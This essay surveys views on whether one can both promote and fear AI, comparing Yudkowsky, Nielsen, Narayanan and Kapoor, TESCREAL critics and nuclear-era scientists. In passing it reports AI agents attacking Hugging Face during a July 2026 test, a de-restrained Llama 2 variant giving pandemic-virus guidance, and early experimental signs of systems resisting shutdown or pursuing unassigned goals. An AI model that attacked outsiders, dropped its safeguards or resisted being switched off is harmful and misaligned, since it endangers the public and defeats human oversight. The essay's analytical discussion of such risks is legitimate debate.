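Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of AI, and Nate Soares is its president. Their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that nobody should build a superintelligence. In *Are you anti-technology?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, they say plainly that they are not. They advocate nuclear energy, ways of making people more intelligent, and cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope that future doctors can revive them). They also support human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a treatment or vaccine.

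They think people who understand the dangers should be free to risk their own lives on a mad invention. They would even applaud some technologies that hurt bystanders who never agreed to the risk. They think the world was better off once it had industrialised, even though London's coal smoke gave many people lung cancer. But they call superintelligence "a very unusual case". London survived its smoke and could clean the air later, but if a superintelligence killed everyone, nobody would be left to enjoy the benefits or repair the damage.

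As Ethics Unwrapped quotes it, their thesis applies only to a superintelligence that any group builds "using anything remotely like current techniques". Someone could accept it and still hope for a superintelligence built some other way.

Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom both came from transhumanism, the movement to enhance human beings through technology. The philosopher Émile Torres traces their history in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*. Both belonged to the Extropians, who organised the movement in the late 1980s and early 1990s, and Bostrom has signed up with a cryonics company. Both did much to spread the fear of superintelligence, but their advice now differs. Yudkowsky wants nobody to build a superintelligence, while Bostrom's paper on timing describes many conditions under which people alive today would gain from launching one despite a large risk.

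Yudkowsky's case is a good reason to distrust the labels. It is much weaker evidence that someone can both support and fear the same technology, because he supports nuclear reactors and cryonics but fears AI.

### A scientist who fears science

Michael Nielsen is conflicted about AI because he fears a technology he has worked on. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, says that much of his work between 2011 and 2015 was on AI, including a book about neural networks. He then began to doubt that the work was wise, and considered changing careers, becoming an activist against AI and taking his book offline. He describes the conflict as sometimes "gut-wrenching".

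Nielsen fears "recipes for ruin", his term for cheap, simple instructions that a small group could follow to do catastrophic damage. As far as he can tell, nobody knows such a recipe today. But researchers once accidentally made a mouse virus far deadlier, and he thinks that if science continues under present institutions, somebody will probably discover a recipe for ruin eventually. A superintelligence would speed up all of science and make that discovery come sooner. An obedient superintelligence could be as dangerous as a rebellious one, since it might obey a dictator or a doomsday cult. Nielsen therefore thinks the main danger is how much power the system gives to whoever is in charge, which could be the system itself.

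Some people who share Nielsen's fear hope that more intelligent humans, or humans with computers connected to their brains, could keep up with AI. Nielsen replies that a world of enhanced people could also discover recipes for ruin.

He also rejects the usual camps. He thinks many "accels" have no right to call themselves optimists, because they resemble a cancer patient who "chooses optimism" by denying the diagnosis. He thinks despair is no better, because optimists are the people with the drive to build the future. He wants a "wise optimism" that accepts the danger and works to reduce it. He calls his programme "coceleration", which means speeding up safety as well as capabilities. Safety includes protections that companies have no commercial reason to provide.

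It is hard to know whether anyone is following this programme successfully, because people would have to be able to tell whether safety was keeping up. Nielsen himself argues that useful knowledge can carry great hidden dangers. Physicists' discoveries between 1901 and 1932 looked entirely beneficial, but they contained the ideas behind the atomic bomb. He considers taxing AI systems in proportion to the harm they might do, but points out that governments disagree widely even about the harm from carbon dioxide. The Obama, Trump and Biden administrations estimated the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide at roughly $50, less than $10 and more than $200 respectively. So two people could both believe in coceleration and still disagree about whether to halt AI development tomorrow.

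Still, unlike Yudkowsky, Nielsen both supports and fears the same thing, science. He hopes it will end hunger, ageing and unnecessary death, and fears it will produce a way to kill everyone. He also has no AI company's product to sell.

### Sceptics who fit neither side

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think both the great hopes and the great fears about AI are exaggerated. In "AI as Normal Technology", an essay published by Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the world. They call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized" and see AI as a tool that people can keep under control.

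"AI as Normal Technology" separates three things that are often confused: inventing better AI methods, turning them into products, and getting people to use those products well. Progress in the first can be very fast without speeding up the other two. Factory owners gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, because they first had to redesign their factories around it. Adoption is even slower where mistakes can do serious harm. Epic, a company that makes hospital software, sold a tool for detecting sepsis that looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of the cases in real hospitals.

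An accelerationist might like this account because Narayanan and Kapoor deny that machines are about to take over. But they also deny that AI will soon bring abundance, and they want governments to regulate its use where errors could do serious harm. They expect AI to cause problems like those of earlier technologies, such as greater inequality.

One claim in their essay has held up less well. They wrote that the benefits and risks of AI come mainly from deploying it rather than developing it, so the speed of research doesn't matter directly. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, before any customer had deployed them. The attack shows that a system can harm outsiders while its developers are still working on it, before factories or hospitals have reorganised to use it. It was nowhere near a catastrophe, and it doesn't show that the economy will change quickly.

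Narayanan and Kapoor also say that they describe the median outcome and have not put probabilities on the alternatives. Someone could therefore expect AI to be a normal technology and still worry about a 5% chance of something much worse. Narayanan and Kapoor want protection against catastrophes, mainly by making society more resilient. They are at least mildly concerned by the definition used here, since they think the danger should change what people do. They oppose drastic restrictions because those would do a lot of harm if AI turned out to be normal. That is a fair point, but restricting AI too little if it turns out not to be normal matters as well, and that mistake may be harder to undo.

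### Do doomers and accelerationists share an ideology?

Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru think so many people both promote AI and predict that it could end the world because the promoters and the doomsayers belong to the same movement. They call it TESCREAL, after transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The first four are forms of the hope that technology will take people beyond ordinary human life. Rationalism here means a community that tries to improve people's reasoning and grew out of a website Yudkowsky founded in 2009. Longtermism is the view that our effects on the distant future are among the most important considerations in ethics.

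Torres's evidence is partly about people and money. Jaan Tallinn was an early investor in the AI company DeepMind and co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which in March 2023 called for a six-month pause on the largest AI models. Buterin, who proposed d/acc, provided much of that institute's funding. Andreessen once called himself a "TESCREAList" in his Twitter profile, though he may have been teasing his critics.

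In Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, Torres writes that the insults accelerationists throw at "decels" give a false impression that the two camps are far apart. According to Torres, both look forward to a future of abundance, space travel and "posthumans" who live indefinitely, and they disagree about whether AI will deliver that future or destroy it. Even Yudkowsky, when asked how many people could be allowed to die to prevent dangerous AI, answered that enough had to survive to rebuild, because then "there's still a chance of reaching the stars someday".

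If this is right, we should expect hope and fear to go together. Anyone who thinks AI could abolish death must think it will be extremely powerful, and anything that powerful might also kill everyone. This combination also gives outsiders a reason to be suspicious. Gebru and Torres argue that talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" helps the people building these systems evade accountability for the harm they do now. They want researchers to work on AI for defined tasks, which people can test properly, instead of systems meant to do everything.

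They also connect the movement with eugenics, the attempt to improve humanity by controlling who has children. Julian Huxley, an early transhumanist, was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. Torres found a racist email that Bostrom had sent to the Extropians' mailing list. Bostrom apologised, but the apology didn't satisfy Torres. This history is a good reason to ask whose lives these thinkers value, but it doesn't help us decide whether a superintelligence would obey its makers.

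In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan grants that Yudkowsky and Andreessen share some unusual assumptions, such as that the future will get very strange very soon, and that pointing this out helps confused outsiders. But Brennan compares the two men to Republicans and Democrats. A medieval peasant would notice that both parties believe in elections and free speech, yet those shared beliefs don't show what either party wants to do about taxes. Plenty of effective altruists fear AI without wanting to become posthuman, though Torres tends to assume that anyone who holds one of the seven beliefs holds the others.

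Brennan thinks the real dispute is about facts. People who expect AI to threaten humanity within 30 years work on AI, and people who don't expect this worry more about climate change, so "the philosophy doesn't really enter into it". That goes slightly too far, because in the decision models two people with identical forecasts can disagree about how long to wait if one gives more weight to future generations.

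But whether people share this ideology is a poor predictor of which AI policy they support. Andreessen and Yudkowsky supposedly share it, but Andreessen wants AI developed as fast as possible and Yudkowsky wants a worldwide halt. Torres criticizes Yudkowsky and rejects the ideology completely but, as Brennan notes, supports a moratorium on AI research that might be permanent, which is closer to Yudkowsky's position than Andreessen's is.

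People can also combine hope with fear without this ideology. Turing, Good and Wiener worried about intelligent machines decades before the Extropians existed. Bohr felt both hope and fear about nuclear technology in 1944 without sharing the ideology's goal of settling the galaxy. About a third of the AI researchers surveyed in 2023 also combined the two, although few of those surveyed had thought much about AI smarter than humans. It is hard to believe that so many of them got this view from a small Californian subculture.

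The TESCREAL claim is strongest as a warning against treating opponents in the AI debate as independent sources. If an accelerationist and a doomer both say that superintelligence is coming soon, but both learned it from the same websites, their agreement is little more evidence than one person's opinion. The claim is also a reason to check what people mean by a catastrophe. Someone who counts the loss of a posthuman future as an existential disaster may want to prevent things that most people would never fear.

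The fear can still be sincere. Ethan Zuckerman, who uses the term TESCREAL critically in Prospect, writes that both doomers and accelerationists sincerely believe their proposals could affect countless future people.

### Sorting people by what they expect and want

*The Stories We Govern By*, by Oldenburg and Papyshev, compares three camps in the AI debate, using one text for each. A text from MIRI represents people who fear extinction, Andreessen's manifesto represents the accelerationists, and a text from the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), where Gebru works, represents critics who focus on harms that AI already does, such as surveillance and racial bias. The paper examines what future each text describes, whose interests it puts first, how it presents science and how much power it attributes to people over what happens.

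The three manifestos present sharply different visions, but this is partly a result of choosing manifestos to compare. People write them to set their views apart from others, and rarely to say that AI is probably good but rather frightening. Comparing the three can show what the purest positions look like but not how many people hold them.

They also concluded that each camp treats AI's path as more or less fixed. This seems wrong about MIRI, which wants an international agreement and an "off switch". The confusion may come from the word "control", which can mean controlling a finished system or controlling whether anyone builds it. Yudkowsky doubts that people can do the first with current methods but insists that they can do the second. Amodei takes nearly the opposite view. He thinks careful developers can make AI safe and calls a halt "infeasible".

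| Who | Expected outcome | Chance of the worst outcome | Preferred pace | Can people control it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Extinction, if anyone builds superintelligence with current methods | Nearly certain | No superintelligence; faster progress in several other fields | Not once it exists, but they can refuse to build it |
| Nielsen | Possibly wonderful, with recipes for ruin likely along the way | Considerable | Safety and capabilities together | Perhaps, but obedient systems are dangerous too |
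| Amodei | Very good if developers are careful | Real, but dependent on people's choices | Slower at the front | Yes, with enough care, though they can't stop it altogether |
| Andreessen | Abundance | Very low | Faster | Yes, machines work for people |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Gradual change over decades | No figure given | No drastic limits; regulation of risky uses | Yes, as with other tools |
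| DAIR | More injustice unless affected communities have power | Not its main worry | Refuse harmful systems | Yes, including by saying no |

Sorting these people by each column would give a different order each time. Nielsen and Andreessen both imagine marvellous futures, but only Nielsen thinks the danger is considerable. Andreessen and DAIR both have little fear of a machine takeover but disagree about almost everything else.

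*Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) warns against reducing the AI debate to a fight between "Ethics" and "Alignment", its names for people worried about AI's present social harms and people worried about losing control of it. The fight became bitter after the March 2023 letter calling for a pause. Each side has real complaints. Ethics researchers saw money and attention go to hypothetical disasters, and companies fired some of them for raising problems that already existed. Alignment researchers felt that critics mocked them instead of answering their arguments. The dispute was so heated that the paper omits some references to protect individuals.

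Yet both groups think that technology companies don't take responsibility seriously and that competition makes them careless. According to the document, the groups differ mainly in how likely they think AI is to escape human control. That disagreement leads to others about how urgent the problem is, who should get the research money and which regulations are reasonable.

So for people who are very afraid, one axis does predict a great deal about what they want. If someone puts the risk of catastrophe at 99.5%, hardly anything else they believe could justify building superintelligence. By the rule g/(1 + g), success would have to make the world 200 times as good before the gamble was worth taking, and the risk exceeds even the 97% threshold in Bostrom's calculation.

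We can't infer what someone wants from a risk estimate of around 10%, the median researcher's estimate in the 2024 survey. That also depends on how much good they expect, whether they think waiting would help and what they expect rivals to do. A low estimate is also less informative than it looks, because the people who dismiss the danger of a machine takeover include both Andreessen, who wants AI development to go faster, and critics who would like to scrap many of the systems we already have.

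### The useful machine and the dangerous machine

People in the AI debate disagree about the nuclear comparison itself. Some critics of Alignment call it a faulty analogy, and Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to compare AI to electricity. The choice of comparison partly determines the conclusion, so it matters where the nuclear one holds.

The nuclear comparison fails most clearly on whether people can keep the benefits without the danger. A country can have reactors without bombs, and inspectors can look for the facilities it would need to turn used fuel into a weapon, but someone who wants a dangerous AI may already have most of it on a hard drive.

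Nielsen describes an experiment by Kevin Esvelt's research group. Participants in a hackathon entered openly malicious requests into two versions of Llama 2, a model whose weights Meta had published, to find out how to obtain and release the 1918 pandemic flu virus. The ordinary version usually refused. The other version, which researchers had tuned to remove its restraints, gave some participants nearly all the key information. They could have found it elsewhere with more effort, so the model may not have made anyone much more dangerous. But the experiment shows how close the useful version of a general-purpose model can be to the harmful one. Companies could slow the spread of harmful versions by keeping their weights secret, but Nielsen doubts this would help for long, because models that were very expensive in 2020 had cheaper and better rivals that anyone could download by 2024.

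The hydrogen bomb is a closer parallel to AI than the nuclear power station is. In 1949 the General Advisory Committee wanted more fission weapons and no hydrogen bomb, just as many people today like the AI they use and don't want a superintelligence. The committee's boundary was weaker than it hoped, because both kinds of weapon could use the same tritium. The boundary in AI is also weak because, as Nielsen points out, selling fairly harmless systems pays for later ones that may be much more dangerous. Someone who subscribes to a chatbot to write better emails is also helping to fund those later systems.

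People can still separate the two to some extent. They can support AI that does one job, as Gebru and Torres recommend, or support general systems up to some limit. The first option gives up many of the benefits that AI companies promise. The second requires somebody to recognise the limit before crossing it. That is harder with AI than it was for the committee, whose members knew which bomb they were discussing.

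### Companies and wartime governments

The United States government paid for the atomic bomb, owned it and decided how to use it. Private companies, competing for customers and investors, now build the leading AI systems. This difference affects what safety the companies provide and how we should judge the people who work for them.

Nielsen thinks companies are good at preventing harm that customers can see. Three Comets, the first commercial jet airliners, crashed within a year. Sales never recovered, and other manufacturers learned to build safer planes. Companies are much worse at preventing harm that is slow, hidden or spread across everyone. Early refrigerators used ammonia, which sometimes leaked and killed people, so manufacturers switched to chemicals called CFCs. Their customers were safer, but the CFCs damaged the ozone layer. Nobody understood this for decades, and stopping it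 took an international treaty. Du Pont, the largest manufacturer, eventually supported phasing out CFCs, partly because it had spent years developing substitutes to sell.

We should therefore expect AI companies to work hard to stop their models from insulting customers or breaking their computers. But markets are bad at handling risks like a small chance of killing everyone, including people who aren't customers. Nielsen doubts that well-meaning employees can change this from inside the companies. He expects the companies to expand safety work when it helps them grow and to support it less when it doesn't. He also notes that people are very good at believing that what benefits them benefits the world, and he would apply this to Amodei's hopes for a "Race to the Top" too.

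The bomb scientists had less financial reason than AI developers to deceive themselves about their motives. The Manhattan Project was a government program with no shareholders, so when Szilard said he worked on the bomb because he feared Germany, we don't have to wonder whether he was protecting an investment in it. An AI developer who gives a similar reason needs stronger evidence to be equally convincing.

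In other ways, AI employees have fewer excuses for staying silent. Military secrecy kept Szilard's petition from the public, and a general kept it from the president. Coxon could resign and tell millions of people why within days. Silence at Los Alamos in 1944 is poor evidence that nobody had doubts. It is somewhat better evidence at an AI company, although employees there do fear losing their jobs or shares.

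The race argument also applies differently to AI companies in the same country. No government could make both America and Germany stop, but Congress could pass a law that slowed down both OpenAI and Anthropic, which are rivals under the same American laws. Someone who builds AI only because a less careful American company would otherwise do it should be asking for such a law. Foreign competitors are harder to restrain, so the argument for racing them is closer to the one from 1939.

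### Proven and disputed dangers

After the Trinity test in July 1945, nobody could doubt that an atomic bomb would work. People disagreed about what governments would do with it. The dispute about superintelligence is more basic, because some experts think it will probably kill everyone and others think the idea makes no sense.

The difference is smaller if we compare AI with the bomb before anyone had built it. In early 1939, Fermi put the chance of a chain reaction at 10%. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry and knew explosives well, called the project "the biggest fool thing we have ever done" and said the bomb would never go off. Two lumps of metal that one person could carry didn't look like something that could destroy a city. So a knowledgeable person's disbelief isn't very good evidence that a new danger is imaginary.

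But although doubters are wrong about some dangers, they are right about many others, and Szilard had evidence for his warning from his neutron experiment with Zinn. Nielsen recalls that Szilard and Einstein could tell Roosevelt which materials mattered, how the reaction would run away and how German trade policy was relevant. Nobody has described the path to an AI catastrophe in such detail. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), whose critics say that their work will destroy the world, complain that the critics have "no standard argument to respond to". They treat Yudkowsky and Soares's book as the nearest thing to one. Even Collier, who takes AI risk seriously, found in *More Was Possible* that the book's premises "aren't fully explained".

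Nielsen gives three reasons why a detailed argument is so hard to produce. If people can describe a route to disaster, it doesn't take a superintelligence to find it. A sufficiently convincing argument would lead people to prevent the disaster. And anyone who works out a realistic plan for killing everyone should hesitate to publish it. Szilard also wanted secrecy, and he solved this last problem by warning the president in private. The first problem is more serious. Nielsen's reasoning may be true, but sceptics are right that it would also protect a false theory from being tested.

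They can still ask for tests of separate parts of the argument, such as whether AI systems pursue goals nobody gave them or try to avoid being switched off. Researchers can run those experiments now and have seen early signs of such behaviour. No single result has yet provided evidence about superintelligence comparable to what the neutron experiment provided about the chain reaction.

It is easier to support a technology while fearing it when the danger is unproven than when it is proven. A developer can justify supporting AI by estimating the risk of catastrophe at 2%, and nobody can show her that it is really 20%. This makes it more common for people to sincerely hold both views, but it also makes self-deception easier, because she can change her estimate a lot without contradicting any known fact.

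### What the bomb can still teach

Despite these differences, the nuclear cases show that people can honestly fear a technology and go on building it, which some people say is impossible. The evidence is in the Franck Report and Bohr's letters, which the scientists wrote before they knew how things would turn out. The claim that this is impossible is about people, not a particular technology, so the nuclear cases also count against it in the AI debate.

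Nuclear history also shows how promoting a technology can conflict with judging its safety. The Atomic Energy Commission did both for reactors until Congress gave the two jobs to different bodies. An AI company that decides whether its next model is safe enough to sell has a similar conflict, and its revenue is also at stake.

Nielsen counts the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and the agreement that saved the ozone layer among humanity's greatest achievements. He thinks they show that people respond better to threats they expect to be worse. This is encouraging, but it depends on people agreeing about the threat. He admits that they don't agree about superintelligence, and that some companies have begun to spread doubt out of self-interest. The non-proliferation treaty also relied on the difference between reactors and bombs, because it promised countries peaceful nuclear energy if they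 gave up weapons. An AI treaty would have to distinguish between more and less powerful versions of the same product.

Nearly everyone on the bomb project kept working after Germany's surrender, but their reasons had changed. Anyone who says today that they build AI because of a dangerous rival could examine this race argument by writing down now what they would do if that rival dropped out, before they know whether they will have to do it.
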